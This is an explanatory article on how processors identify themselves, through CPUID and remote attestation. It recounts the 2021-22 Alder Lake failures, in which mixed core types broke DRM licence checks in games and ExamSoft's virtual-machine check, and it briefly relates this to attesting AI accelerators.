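# Mismatched hardware identity: the Alder Lake licensing failures and the attestation of AI chips

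## How a processor identifies itself to software, and how it can prove it

Hardware identity is the set of facts that software uses to recognise the chip, or the whole machine, that it runs on. A video player needs these facts to use faster instructions where the processor has them, and a game publisher needs them to restrict a purchased copy to the buyer's computer. In most such cases the program relies on a self-report, which is unsigned information that the hardware or its driver provides about itself.

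In late 2021, the licence checks in dozens of PC games treated a single Intel Alder Lake processor as two computers because it had two kinds of core. Accelerators, the chips that do most AI computation, also report facts about themselves, and some proposals for overseeing AI would have outsiders use such facts to establish which chips a company holds and what it runs on them. An accelerator that described itself inconsistently might mislead such a check. No known published work makes this comparison, and no accelerator failure of the Alder Lake sort has been documented, so the link is an inference from how two mechanisms work. One is an instruction that any program can run and that returns plain numbers. The other is remote attestation, in which hardware sends signed evidence of its identity and state to a distant checker.

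### Cores, and programs that move between them

A core is the part of a processor that carries out a program's instructions. Most PC processors now have several, so they can run several programs at once. Some cores can run two streams of instructions at the same time, and the operating system counts each such core as two logical processors. The example machine in the Linux man page *sched_setaffinity(2)* has two such cores, and therefore four logical processors.

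A running program consists of one or more threads, each a sequence of instructions that the operating system can start and stop separately. The operating system's scheduler decides which core each thread runs on and for how long. It may stop a thread after a few milliseconds to let another use the core, then resume it a moment later on a different core. Before the switch, the operating system saves the contents of the thread's registers (the small storage slots inside a core that hold the numbers in use). It then loads them on the new core, so the thread continues from the instruction where it stopped. The thread runs slightly slower at first because the new core's cache, its small fast memory, does not yet hold the thread's data. Otherwise, the program cannot detect the move from its own logic.

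A programmer can limit this movement. On Linux, each thread has an affinity mask, a list of the logical processors on which it may run, and the system moves the thread if it is on a processor outside the list. According to the Linux man-pages, the system may also silently narrow the list. Most programs leave the choice to the scheduler, and chip makers want them to. In its *Game Dev Guide for 12th Gen Intel Core Processor*, which covers Alder Lake, Intel advises developers to avoid hard limits because they stop the operating system from placing work well. Intel reserves pinning a thread to a single processor for extremely rare cases, and one of its two examples is reading the processor's identity.

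According to the same guide, Windows on these chips assigns work to the fastest cores first, moves the overflow from heavily threaded programs to slower cores, and tries to run background tasks on the most efficient ones. It may use different priorities when a laptop is on battery. So the core that runs a given line of a program depends on what else the machine is doing, and a program that reads a fact about "the processor" reads it from whichever core it is running on.

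### What CPUID returns

On x86, the processor architecture of nearly all Windows PCs, software reads such facts with the CPUID instruction, which Intel introduced in 1993. Before then, programmers told processor models apart with test code that exploited small differences in their behaviour.

A program puts a number in one register and executes the CPUID instruction, and the core writes the result to four 32-bit registers. The number selects a leaf, or page of information, and a second register can select a sub-page. Leaf 0 gives the manufacturer as twelve characters, such as "GenuineIntel" or "AuthenticAMD", and the highest leaf number the processor supports. Leaf 1 gives the family, the model within the family, the stepping (a revision number), and dozens of single-bit flags that each mark a feature as present or absent.

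Leaf 4, on Intel processors, describes the caches available to the core that runs the instruction. It gives dimensions, and the program multiplies them:

cache size = line size × lines per tag × ways × sets

The largest cache on an Intel chip code-named Crystalwell holds 64 × 16 × 16 × 8,192 = 134,217,728 bytes, or 128 mebibytes.

Almost everything the CPUID instruction returns describes a type of chip. Two processors of the same model and revision, with the same settings, return the same family, features and cache sizes. A few fields vary within one chip, even if all its cores are alike. Leaf 1, for instance, includes a number that distinguishes each logical processor from the others. Intel says this variation is by design. CPUID has always described a core, although most programmers could treat the result as describing the whole computer.

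Any program can run the CPUID instruction without prompting the user for permission. According to the manual text in Intel's *CPUID*, it "can be executed at any privilege level". An x86 processor has several privilege levels, with the core of the operating system at the most privileged and ordinary applications at the least. Instructions that could disturb other programs are reserved for the operating system, but CPUID only reads information, which applications can use to pick the fastest version of a routine.

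This method is convenient, but the answer doesn't prove where it came from. It consists of numbers in registers, which are produced without a secret key and aren't tied to a particular piece of silicon. Someone who receives a copy over a network must therefore trust the sender's claim that a processor produced them.

Other software can also supply the numbers, often for good reasons. Apple's Rosetta 2, which runs x86 programs on Apple's ARM-based chips, returns "GenuineIntel" on a machine with no Intel processor. Cloud companies run many virtual machines on one physical server under the control of a program called a hypervisor. AMD notes in a January 2020 white paper on protecting virtual machines that hypervisors typically intercept CPUID and substitute their own values. One purpose is to hide features that only some servers have, so that a customer's virtual machine can move between servers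 without trouble.

For a short time, CPUID could also identify an individual chip. In 1999 Intel gave each Pentium III a 96-bit serial number, which an application could assemble from leaf 3 and leaf 1. IT World Canada pointed out that software vendors could use it to tie licences to individual machines, as some mainframe software had done. Privacy groups were alarmed, and a January 1999 letter to Intel's chief executive, included in the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), objected that websites could capture the number. In April 2000 a news report forwarded by the mailing list Politech (2000) quoted an unnamed Intel source as saying that the company had left the serial number out of its next chip because the gains did not make up for the bad reputation. AMD never offered an equivalent through CPUID. On current PC processors, the instruction identifies the type of chip but not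 the individual chip.

### Hardware fingerprints and the licences that depend on them

A publisher that wants to bind a licence to one computer therefore has to assemble an identity from whatever information software can read from it. Digital rights management (DRM), the software that enforces the terms of a licence, often does this. The exact combination varies by product, but the general method is old.

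When the customer first starts the program, the licence software collects several properties of the machine, such as the processor's CPUID values, the serial number of a disk and the address of a network card. It joins them in a fixed order and computes a hardware fingerprint from them with a hash function, which turns any input into a short string and gives an unrelated string if the input changes at all. The software sends the fingerprint to the publisher's server with proof of purchase, and the server records that the licence has been activated on that machine. Licences often permit only a small number of activations. At later starts, the software computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the original. If the two match, the program runs. If they differ, the software treats the machine as a different computer and asks for a new activation or refuses to start.

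In symbols, the fingerprint of a machine *m* is

F(m) = H(v₁(m), v₂(m), …, vₙ(m))

where H is the hash function and each v is one property. The notation contains an assumption, which is that every v depends on the machine and on nothing else. For a CPUID value the accurate form is v(m, c), where *c* is the core on which the thread was running when it read the value. The formula holds only if v(m, c) is the same for every core in the machine, or if the software always reads from the same core.

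For decades, developers could safely assume that the values they used to identify a PC would be the same on all its cores. Nearly every PC processor had identical cores, which reported the same family, model and cache sizes. A developer who included the number of the logical processor by mistake would probably have noticed in testing, because the fingerprint would have changed from one start to the next. Testing gave no such warning about a value that matched across the cores of every test machine. The assumption was safe for so long that few people had reason to write it down. Intel did document an exception for hybrid processors, which have more than one kind of core on a chip. In its guide, Intel tells developers who build a hash from CPUID to use only leaves whose data stays the same between core types.

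Processor values are also poorly suited to the fingerprint. They do little to tell machines apart, since many chips of the same model share them, yet the match fails if even one of them varies. Hashing makes this worse because it hides how much differs, so a machine with one altered cache figure fails the match just as a machine with every part replaced does. A more tolerant scheme stores the properties separately and accepts a computer if most of them still agree, which lets a customer change a disk without losing the licence. Its designers still have to guess which properties will stay the same.

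### Remote attestation, step by step

Licence software computes a fingerprint from unsigned data on a machine the customer controls. Remote attestation relies on hardware that holds a secret key, which lets someone far away check a signature that only that hardware could have made.

The standard vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Its RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, separates the parties by role. The *attester* is the device whose trustworthiness is in question. The *verifier* examines the device's evidence. The *relying party* uses the verifier's finding to make a decision; for example, a bank's server might refuse to transact with a machine in an unknown condition. The *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device.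 One company may fill several of these roles.

The procedure starts in the factory. A chain of checks has to begin with a component that nothing earlier has checked, called the **root of trust**. This is commonly code in permanent memory or a small security processor on the chip. The manufacturer equips it with a **device identity key**, a secret key unique to that chip, which has a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature was made with the secret key, without learning the secret key. If the manufacturer generates the secret key outside the chip and copies it in, it has to protect it at every step. Alternatively, the chip can generate the secret key internally, so that it never leaves the chip. Either way, the manufacturer must be certain that the public key it records belongs to a genuine device.

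The manufacturer then signs a **certificate** for the public half of the key. In this certificate, called the endorsement, the manufacturer states that the key is inside a real product it made and that the product protects the key properly.

Each time the device starts, it **measures its firmware**, the low-level software that runs before the operating system. Measuring software means computing a hash of it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in permanent memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system before starting that. The bootloader must not be able to change its own record, so the permanent code either signs the record or stores it where later software cannot alter it.

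To check a device, the verifier sends a **fresh challenge**, an unpredictable number called a nonce. The device signs the nonce together with its claims, which are individual statements about its hardware and software, to produce the **signed evidence**. If the nonce in the evidence matches the one the verifier sent, the device must have signed after the verifier chose it, so a recording of an earlier exchange will not pass. The claims may still be older than the signature, since they can hold values recorded when the device last started, weeks before. Under the RFC, the signer is responsible for making sure that old values are still true.

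The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the manufacturer's key, which it already holds. Then it compares the claims with **reference values**, the values that acceptable hardware and firmware should produce. A policy can require an exact match, accept any value in a range or list, or check one claim against another. If legitimate devices differ, a policy that lists too few variants will flag some of them as suspect. Someone also has to supply the reference values and keep them current. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a 2026 proposal for a reference-value format, which calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise evidence for itself. The verifier appraises the evidence and sends a signed result to the relying party, which decides what to do with it.

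In AMD's server processors, for example, a security processor on the chip signs reports on the virtual machines that run there. AMD derives the signing key from the firmware's version numbers and a secret fused into the chip, so the key is unique to one chip running one set of firmware, and old firmware cannot produce the signature of a newer release. This lets a customer check the firmware version, whereas earlier generations of the technology relied on the firmware to report its own version number.

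### What the signature covers

A valid signature shows which device issued the evidence and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its claims are correct. The RFC deliberately leaves the content of claims open, and Birkholz and colleagues list reading system registers and calling into other subsystems among the ways to collect them. A claim based on a register reading can have the same weakness as a CPUID value, because a reading taken on another part of the chip might have been different. This is an inference from the architecture, and the RFC reports no such case.

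Under AMD's design, a virtual machine can pass attestation even though its software has worked from a wrong description of the processor. A hypervisor can supply false CPUID values, some of which could lead to security faults, so AMD added an optional check. The security processor confirms that the reported features do not exceed what the hardware has and that certain sensitive values are right. Software in the virtual machine can then read a table of checked values. However, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the attestation report does not measure the contents of that table. Unless the operating system took its values from the table at every stage of startup, attestation gives the owner no assurance that it never received incorrect ones.

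Much of the confusion about hardware identity comes from running together separate questions, such as which model a chip is and which individual chip it is. Birkholz and colleagues describe a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. A manufacturer's certificate shows that a laptop is genuine, but the company also needs a list of its own devices' keys. In other cases, a device needs to prove that it is genuine without disclosing which one it is. Direct anonymous attestation lets a device do this by proving only that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices, which addresses the sort of worry that led Intel to abandon its serial number.

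A measurement can show which software a device loaded, but not how long that software ran or what data it processed. The RFC does allow evidence to include telemetry, so a device could sign a running count of its operations. The verifier would then depend on the component that keeps the count.

| Question | CPUID | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is this? | Yes, as an unsigned self-report from one core | Yes, if the certificate or a signed claim names the model |
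| Which individual chip is this? | No, on current PC processors | Yes, through the device identity key, unless the scheme hides it on purpose |
| What state is it in? | Hardly: it lists available features and gives no evidence about firmware | Yes, for the parts that the device measures, as of the time of measurement |
| What has it computed? | No | Not by itself (an inference): a trusted component would have to record the work and include the record in the signed claims |

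## October 2021 to January 2022: games that took one chip for two computers

Alder Lake is Intel's code name for its 12th generation of Core processors, which went on sale on 4 November 2021. They were Intel's first desktop processors with two kinds of core on one chip, a design that phone makers had used for years. The performance cores, or P-cores, are large and fast, and each can run two threads at once. The efficiency cores, or E-cores, are smaller, draw less power and run one thread each. The top model at launch, the Core i9-12900K, has eight of each. Windows counts them as 24 logical processors, 16 on the P-cores and 8 on the E-cores.

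Both kinds of core execute the same instructions, so the operating system can move a thread from one to the other in the middle of a task. Intel's guide for game developers described the cores as functionally identical to a programmer, apart from their speed and efficiency. It listed two exceptions, the first being the CPUID instruction.

### Warnings before the launch

The guide came out some weeks before the processors, and its closing Q&A for developers covered DRM. Many publishers buy their licence software from a specialist and build it into the game. Intel advised developers who had done this to ask the supplier whether its product supported hybrid processors, because such software "might use CPU detection". Before the launch, btarunr quoted the passage in *Intel "Alder Lake" has Compatibility Issues with Older Versions of Denuvo DRM*, and expected little trouble with games less than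 about three years old, since their developers were still issuing updates, but more with older ones.

Intel named only one supplier, Denuvo, which belongs to the security company Irdeto. Irdeto's post *Intel's 12th-generation Alder Lake processor* (26 October 2021) repeated the warning that software such as Denuvo might not accept the new chips as legitimate systems. Irdeto expected almost every game with Denuvo to run unchanged. A "very limited number" of older titles would need new protection and a patch, which publishers would have to send to their customers. Without the patch, a game might in rare cases crash, "sometimes hours within the gameplay". According to the post, Denuvo had already contacted the publishers of these games and given them the patches.

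If that is right, Intel, Denuvo and the publishers all knew about the fault before the chip went on sale. Intel had also told reviewers in briefings that 32 games were affected, but did not name them, according to a PCMag report quoted in Slashdot's *Over 50 PC Games Are Incompatible With Intel's Alder Lake CPUs*.

### The launch and Intel's list

PCMag used Ubisoft's *Assassin's Creed: Valhalla*, one of the affected games, to measure processor speed, and on the 12900K it crashed halfway through the test or failed to start. In PC Gamer's *Here are the games that don't work on Intel Alder Lake*, Jacob Ridley reported trouble with the same game. In Digital Trends' *Update your PC*, Jacob Roach described a game that usually crashed straight after starting and ran more slowly than expected the few times it loaded. But in *All games impacted by the Alder Lake/DRM issues have now been fixed*, Thubron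 reported never encountering the fault while playing *Valhalla* on an Alder Lake PC, even without a workaround.

On launch day Intel published a list of the games it knew were affected. Of these, 22 failed on both Windows 10 and Windows 11, and another 29 failed only on Windows 10. They included *Mortal Kombat 11*, *FIFA 20*, *Monopoly Plus* and *Tourist Bus Simulator*. Mott noticed in *Intel Offers Workaround for DRM Issues Affecting Certain Games and CPUs* that one title, *Maneater*, appeared twice.

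*Alder-Lake-CPUs* (Rißka, 2021) reproduced the text that accompanied the list. Intel expected a Windows 11 update in mid-November to fix some of the 22 games (eleven, by Mott's count) and was working with developers on the rest. People who played the other 29 could upgrade to Windows 11 or use a workaround until a patch arrived. Intel also promised to update the list weekly.

The day after the launch, Denuvo's managing director, Reinhard Blaukovitsch, sent PC Gamer a statement that matched the October post almost word for word. In PC Gamer's *Some games still need a fix for Intel Alder Lake* (2021), Ridley took it to mean that Denuvo had done its part and that the developers now had to apply the patches. Intel's support page *Why Can Digital Rights Management (DRM) Crash Some Games on 12th Gen* also said that the vendor had found a fix and was distributing it. Denuvo described the affected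 games as old, but the list included *Valhalla*, which was a year old, and *Madden 22*, which had come out that August.

### Why a check could pass and later fail

According to Intel's support page, certain DRM software may misidentify the E-cores as "another system". The game then crashes at launch or during play, or shuts down unexpectedly. Neither Intel nor Irdeto has published which facts about the processor cause this error.

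The likely explanation is that P-cores and E-cores report different values for some CPUID fields, which Intel's developer guide warned developers not to hash. A licence check that hashed them, whether written before or after the warning, would compute a different hardware fingerprint on each kind of core. This is a strong inference, but Denuvo's maker has not documented what goes into its fingerprint, and accounts conflict over whether early chips also reported different model numbers for the two.

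A made-up licence check shows how the fault would play out. Suppose that the software builds its fingerprint from a disk's serial number *d*, a network card's address *n* and the core type. On Alder Lake, software finds the core type in CPUID leaf 1AH, where the top eight bits of one register hold 40H on a P-core and 20H on an E-core. (The H marks a hexadecimal number, so these are 64 and 32.) One computer then has two possible fingerprints:

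on a P-core: F = H(d, n, 40H)

on an E-core: F = H(d, n, 20H)

The disk and the network card are the same in both lines. But the two hashes have nothing in common, so the software cannot determine whether they came from the same PC or two different ones.

Suppose also that the software first ran on a P-core and stored that fingerprint, and that it repeats the check now and then while the game is running. Each check runs on whichever core the scheduler has chosen. If the scheduler picked among the 24 logical processors of a 12900K at random, it would pick an E-core 8 times in 24, and one check in three would fail. The chance that *k* checks in a row all pass is

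(1 − 8/24)ᵏ = (2/3)ᵏ

For five checks, this is 32/243, or about 13%. The other two models on sale at launch have fewer E-cores, so the same made-up check would fail less often on them.

| Processor | Logical processors on P-cores | Logical processors on E-cores | Chance that one check fails | Chance that five checks all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core i9-12900K | 16 | 8 | 1 in 3 | 13% |
| Core i7-12700K | 16 | 4 | 1 in 5 | 33% |
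| Core i5-12600K | 12 | 4 | 1 in 4 | 24% |

Assuming random placement overstates how often a game would fail, because Windows tries to give demanding work to the fastest cores first. If instead only one check in fifty lands on an E-core, and the software checks every five minutes, five checks in a row would pass 90% of the time. The first failure would come after fifty checks on average, or a little over four hours of play, and half of all sessions would fail within three hours. This matches Irdeto's October warning of crashes hours into a game. A check that ran on an E-core during start-up would stop the game from loading at all, the other symptom Intel listed. The model could also explain why reviewers had conflicting experiences with *Valhalla*, since whether a session survived would depend on what else the computer was doing.

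Core type stands in here for whichever values the real software read. According to the guide, Intel's reference manual had the details of that leaf by March 2020. *FIFA 19* and *F1 2019* are older than that, so their licence software probably never read core type itself. Any other value that differed between the two kinds of core would have had the same effect.

The model is a weaker explanation for why 29 of the games failed on Windows 10 but ran on Windows 11. A chip gives the same CPUID values under either system, so the difference presumably lay in which cores Windows ran the check on or in something else that the licence software read. Windows 11 was the first version to support Thread Director, circuitry in the processor that gives the scheduler information about how well each core suits the current work. Better placement might have kept the checks on P-cores, but a game would never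 fail only if its checks never ran on E-cores, and a scheduler that only prefers P-cores does not guarantee that. Intel did not explain the difference in its notices.

### The Scroll Lock workaround

While owners waited for patches, Intel offered them a way to take the E-cores out of use. The owner first had to restart the PC and switch on Legacy Game Compatibility Mode, a one-time change in the settings of the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine). After that, pressing the Scroll Lock key before starting a game put the E-cores on standby, and pressing it again afterwards brought them back.

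With the E-cores on standby, every thread has to run on a P-core. In the made-up check, the core type would then always be 40H, and the fingerprint would always match one stored on a P-core. If the software had stored its first fingerprint on an E-core, a case Intel doesn't mention, the workaround would have caused a mismatch at every check until the customer activated the game again.

The workaround left a 12900K without a third of its logical processors for as long as the game ran. It also worked only if the maker of the motherboard, the PC's main circuit board, had included the option in its BIOS. Intel told owners who could not find the option to ask their BIOS vendor when it would arrive. Gigabyte and MSI released BIOS versions that could disable the E-cores, according to Digital Trends. ASUS was preparing a similar mode, according to Neowin's *Remember the Alder Lake DRM bug on Windows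 10 and 11*, which cited PCMag.

### From 51 games to none

The Windows 11 update arrived in mid-November and fixed a batch of the games, according to Club386. Intel revised its list later than it had promised. Roach found the list still full about a week before Intel shortened it at the beginning of December. Peak (2021), in *Intel Alder Lake DRM Issue Nearly Resolved*, reproduced the shortened list, which had three titles left: *Assassin's Creed: Valhalla*, *Fernbus Simulator* and *Madden 22*. *Madden 22* came off the list next, leaving two.

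On 11 January 2022, Irdeto announced in *Alder Lake's incompatibility issue fixed* (2022) that the number of affected games was down to zero. Intel replaced its list with a notice, last reviewed on 25 January, that game patches or operating system updates had fixed every game it had originally identified. Some people had feared that the fault would leave a few older games broken for good, according to Lilly in *All Games Now Play Nice With Alder Lake*, but this did not happen.

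Tom's Hardware's *Intel Fixes Most DRM Issues With Alder Lake* credited the fixes to DRM updates, Windows updates, and developers who removed the DRM from their games. One of those games was *Star Wars Jedi: Fallen Order*, which dropped Denuvo entirely, according to an update to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Intel 12th Gen Alder Lake CPUs aren't playing nice with DRM*.

Intel said that Windows updates resolved most of the cases, while Denuvo said that its fixes were ready before the launch and were waiting for developers to apply them. Both statements can be true, since a publisher may delay testing and releasing a patch that already exists. But if a Windows update was enough for most of the games, most of them did not need the new protection Denuvo had described in order to run. Intel did not publish what the updates changed.

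Denuvo did not describe its own patches either. In the made-up check, leaving out the core type, or pinning the thread to one logical processor before reading the core type, would give each computer a single fingerprint. Leaving out values makes two computers slightly more likely, in principle, to share a fingerprint, though the effect is small for processor values.

### How many games were affected

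Published counts of the affected games run from 32 to more than 90. Intel gave reviewers the figure of 32 before the launch. The list Intel published on 4 November has 51 different titles, in groups of 22 and 29. Club386 counted 52, probably because *Maneater* appears twice.

The higher figure appeared a month later, in December, when Tom's Hardware wrote that a list of over 90 titles had shrunk to three and Digital Trends wrote that Intel had revealed over 90 at launch. Corrigan, in *Alder Lake DRM issue fixed for all but three games*, also gave the original number as 90, but referred readers to PC Gamer's November list, which has 51. In January, Irdeto itself wrote that over 90 popular titles with Denuvo had been incompatible, and Thubron wrote that Intel had placed 90 on its list. Other reporters gave the lower figure, with Neowin reporting around 50 games and Lilly over 50.

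None of the reports that give the higher figure lists 90 names. Counting games separately for each version of Windows gives only 73, from 22 games on two versions and 29 on one. Intel may have added titles during November, when it was supposed to be revising the list weekly. Irdeto may also have counted games that never appeared on Intel's list, since it knew which of its customers' products used the older protection, or it may have taken the number from the press. Only the 51 titles can be checked by name, but Irdeto's "over 90" deserves some weight because its software was at fault and a larger number made the company look worse.

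In all the known failures, software refused people who had paid for it. These were false alarms, in which a check flags honest hardware as suspect. Intel's and Irdeto's notices contain no sign that the fault let anyone play without a licence, and the likely mechanism makes that improbable. A fingerprint check accepts the wrong computer only if it gets the same value from two different machines, and extra variation inside one machine does not make that more likely. Techdirt's *DRM Breaking Games Again, This Time Due To New Intel Chip Architecture* (2021) used the episode to argue that DRM almost always punishes paying customers and does next to nothing against piracy. A software mistake did hurt paying customers here, but the failures provide no measure of how much copying Denuvo prevents.

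### The exam software that suspected a virtual machine

Intel's closing notice covered only the games on its list. Six months later, other software turned out to reject the same generation of processors, which Intel had announced for laptops in January 2022. Many American law graduates use ExamSoft's program Examplify to type their answers in the bar exam, which they must pass to practise. The exam was scheduled for 26 and 27 July. That month, as Reuters reported, ExamSoft emailed candidates to say that Examplify would not work on Windows laptops with Intel's newest chips, and some of them had to look for older machines.

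The games apparently took a familiar computer for a second one, but this failure came from a check for virtual machines. Examplify refuses to run inside a virtual machine, where a candidate could keep notes or other programs open outside its control. The new processors were "triggering Examplify's automatic virtual machine check", according to an ExamSoft notice that The Verge reported and Slashdot's *Intel's 12th Gen CPU Can't Handle the Bar Exam* quoted, so the exam software was treating physical computers as simulated ones.

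ExamSoft did not explain what triggered the check. CPUID may again have been involved, though this is only an inference. Hypervisors often replace CPUID values with their own, so a program looking for virtual machines might treat an inconsistent processor description as a warning sign. A hybrid chip could produce such a description even when no virtual machine is running. But Examplify had made the same mistake before on a computer whose Intel processor had only one kind of core. In July 2018, California's bar examiners warned that it would report a virtual machine on Apple's new MacBook Pro, according to a notice reprinted in Above the Law's *Want To Use Your New Computer To Take The Bar Exam?* (2018). The check could evidently misfire on new hardware for other reasons, so the 2022 failure is weaker evidence about hybrid processors than the game failures are.

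Beth Kaimowitz of the University of New Mexico School of Law told the ABA Journal that, according to an ExamSoft technician, Examplify usually would not open at all on a 12th-generation laptop, but sometimes would download once and then fail to open after a restart. This inconsistency resembles the games' behavior. A check that depended on the core it ran on could cause it, but so could many other faults, and the account is second-hand.

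In ABA Journal's *Shortly before July bar exam, ExamSoft announces new Windows laptops likely won't*, Kaimowitz also said that ExamSoft had no workaround. Candidates with the new laptops had to find another computer or write their answers by hand. Emery Berger, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the journal that he could see why the company might not have anticipated the problem. According to ExamSoft's *Minimum System Requirements*, Examplify now runs on any x86 or ARM processor that the operating system supports, but the company still bars virtual machines.

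## What the cores reported differently, and how mixed processors are made to look alike

The made-up licence check read the core type because Intel documents how that value differs between P-cores and E-cores. A widely repeated account attributes the licensing failures to a more basic value, the model number. According to this account, the two kinds of core in early Alder Lake chips returned different model numbers until Intel made them match with new microcode, the updatable code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. The best-known versions cite no Intel document or measurement for the differing numbers, and most of the evidence suggests the numbers did not differ.

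### One model number or two

Leaf 1 packs the family, model and stepping into a single value, the processor's signature. Intel's August 2025 specification update for the 12th generation lists one signature for each die (the piece of silicon inside the finished part) and no separate signatures for P-cores and E-cores (Intel, 2025). The die with eight cores of each kind has the signature 90672H. The final 2 is the stepping, the 6 is the family, and the 9 and 7 together form the model number, 97H. The die for mainstream laptops has the signature 906A3H, so its model number is 9AH.

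Intel gave the model numbers 97H and 9AH to different Alder Lake products. *x86/cpu* (Kammela, 2021), a change that an Intel engineer made to the Linux kernel that January, added 9AH as the number for mobile Alder Lake chips, directly below an existing entry for 97H. In one version of the story, a single chip returns 9AH while all its cores are on and 97H once the owner disables the E-cores. The story may have started when someone saw both numbers under the name Alder Lake and took them for the two kinds of core, but this is only a guess.

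The way the games were fixed also counts against a microcode fix. New microcode would have removed the mismatch for every game on a PC at once, but games came off Intel's list in batches. Intel credited game patches and its work with Microsoft and the publishers, according to Digital Trends' *Intel says its Alder Lake gaming CPU issues have been fixed*. This evidence is not conclusive, because Windows updates can include microcode.

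Intel's table dates from 2025, so it doesn't show what a chip returned on launch day, and an early fault could have been fixed years earlier. The same document lists errata, Intel's term for known design defects. None of the errata titles added up to January 2024 mentions mismatched model numbers. However, Intel removed two errata in January 2022 and a third that September, and the current edition does not describe them. Prototype chips may also have behaved differently from the ones Intel sold. Reading leaf 1 on both kinds of core, on a launch-day chip with its original microcode, would settle whether their model numbers differed. For now, the better-supported account is that the cores shared a model number and differed in other fields.

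### The fields that did differ

The differences are real features of the two core designs. On the desktop die with eight cores of each kind, they include the following.

| Property | P-core | E-core |
|---|---|---|
| Signature (leaf 1) | 90672H | 90672H |
| Core type (leaf 1AH) | 40H | 20H |
| First-level data cache (leaf 4) | 48 KB | 32 KB |
| First-level instruction cache (leaf 4) | 32 KB | 64 KB |
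| Second-level cache (leaf 4) | 1.25 MB for one core | 2 MB for a cluster of cores |
| Threads per core | 2 | 1 |

A licence check that hashed any row except the first would get two fingerprints from one computer. The cache sizes plausibly caused the failures in older games, since leaf 4 existed long before leaf 1AH.

Developers could easily have missed the danger, because Intel's engineers stressed how similar the cores were. In October 2020, Ricardo Neri of Intel proposed that Linux record each core's type, and wrote that some features might be present on only one type. Thomas Gleixner, a senior kernel developer, objected to the vague justification. Another participant replied in the mailing-list thread, *x86* (2020), that the cores were "architecturally the same". By April 2021, the note accompanying the finished change instead said that all cores list the same features in CPUID and that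 software can move between them without special provisions (Neri 2021, *x86/cpufeatures*).

That statement is compatible with Intel's later warning to game developers, because features are only part of what CPUID returns. It returned the same flags for the instructions a program may use on both kinds of core, but different descriptions of their caches. An earlier draft by Neri, quoted in Petkov (2021), *x86/cpu*, said the cores might also differ in ways the feature flags do not cover, such as the number of performance counters, which count events such as cache misses, and the wiring of the registers that record hardware errors. Neri expected these differences not to matter to most software.

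VMware's hypervisor, ESXi, failed much more obviously than the games. It expected every core in a processor to have the same characteristics, as Lam (2023) explained in *Video of ESXi install workaround for Fatal CPU mismatch on feature*. On an Alder Lake PC, the installer stopped at a purple error screen. *ESXi 7 and 8 Installation fails with "Fatal CPU mismatch on feature"* (2022) reproduced the message, which listed three mismatched values: threads per core, cores per package and cores per die.

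On one machine, ESXi got 16 cores per package from a logical processor on a two-thread core and 32 from one on a single-thread core. Since 2 × 16 and 1 × 32 both equal 32, the cores probably reported the same total, and ESXi created the mismatch by dividing that total by each core's thread count. This is an inference from the error log, but it shows how correct readings can produce a contradiction when the software assumes identical cores.

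The uniformity check dates from ESXi 7.0, according to Broadcom's *ESXi PSOD with "Fatal CPU mismatch on feature"*, and an owner can turn it off with a start-up setting. ESXi reads every core before it starts work, so it finds a mismatch at the first attempt, while licence software that reads one core at a time may take hours.

### The same instructions on every core

The main worry for the designers of hybrid chips was that a program might use an instruction that only some cores could carry out; fingerprints were a minor concern. For example, a program might run CPUID on a P-core, find AVX-512 (instructions that each process 512 bits of data at once), and select its AVX-512 routine. If the scheduler then moves the thread to an E-core, which lacks those instructions, the core raises an error, and the program crashes unless the operating system intervenes.

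An operating system could catch the error and move the thread back to a P-core, but Intel chose to make the two instruction sets equal instead. AnandTech's *Instruction Sets* described the changes in August 2021. The E-cores gained AVX2, an older set that processes 256 bits at a time and that no earlier core in their family had supported. They also gained a version of Intel's neural-network instructions rewritten to work with AVX2. The P-cores lost AVX-512, though their silicon still contained the circuits for it because Intel planned to use the same core design in server processors.

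In set notation, if F(c) is the set of features that core *c* supports, the features that are safe for every program to use are

S = F(c₁) ∩ F(c₂) ∩ … ∩ F(cₙ)

Threads can move freely between cores only if they are limited to the features that all the cores share, and here those did not include AVX-512.

AnandTech's August article said that Intel would fuse AVX-512 off, permanently disabling the circuits in the factory, so the instructions would be unavailable even with the E-cores switched off. This was not true of the first chips. AnandTech's *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review* found that, with the E-cores disabled on an ASUS motherboard, a BIOS option could turn AVX-512 on. The P-cores then supported essentially the full set of instructions intended for Intel's next server chips. Intel later blocked the option with microcode. In a support notice, it acknowledged that it had not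 fused off the feature on certain early desktop products and said that it planned to do so from then on.

For a time, one chip could return two different feature lists depending on its BIOS settings, and two chips sold under the same name could differ in which features their owners could turn on. A fingerprint that included the AVX-512 flags would have changed with the setting. A missing flag meant that software could not use AVX-512 at that moment, but the chip might still have had the circuits for it.

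### Answers from the operating system or the hypervisor

Most phones use Arm processors, many of them hybrid. On 64-bit Arm, an ordinary program cannot directly read the registers that list a core's features. If it tries, the processor hands control to the operating system. Linux then returns a "sanitised" value that it has worked out in advance from all the cores, so the program gets the same value whichever core it runs on.

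Linux reports a feature as present only if every core has it, as Intel did in hardware. For numerical values, the safe choice depends on how they are used. A program that clears memory from a cache one line at a time has to use the smallest line size found on any core, or it will skip some lines. A program that spaces out data so that no two items share a line needs the largest. The sanitised description may therefore match none of the real cores, but it is still the right one for a program that can run on any of them.

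Linux makes an exception for the Arm register that holds a core's manufacturer and part number. A program that reads it gets the value for the core it is running on at the time. On a phone with two core designs, a licence check that hashed this register could fail the same way the games did. This is an inference from how the register works, not a reported case.

On x86, a program's CPUID instruction normally runs directly on the processor, so the operating system cannot substitute its own answer. Many Intel processors have a setting that lets the operating system intercept the instruction, but Linux leaves it off unless a program requests it.

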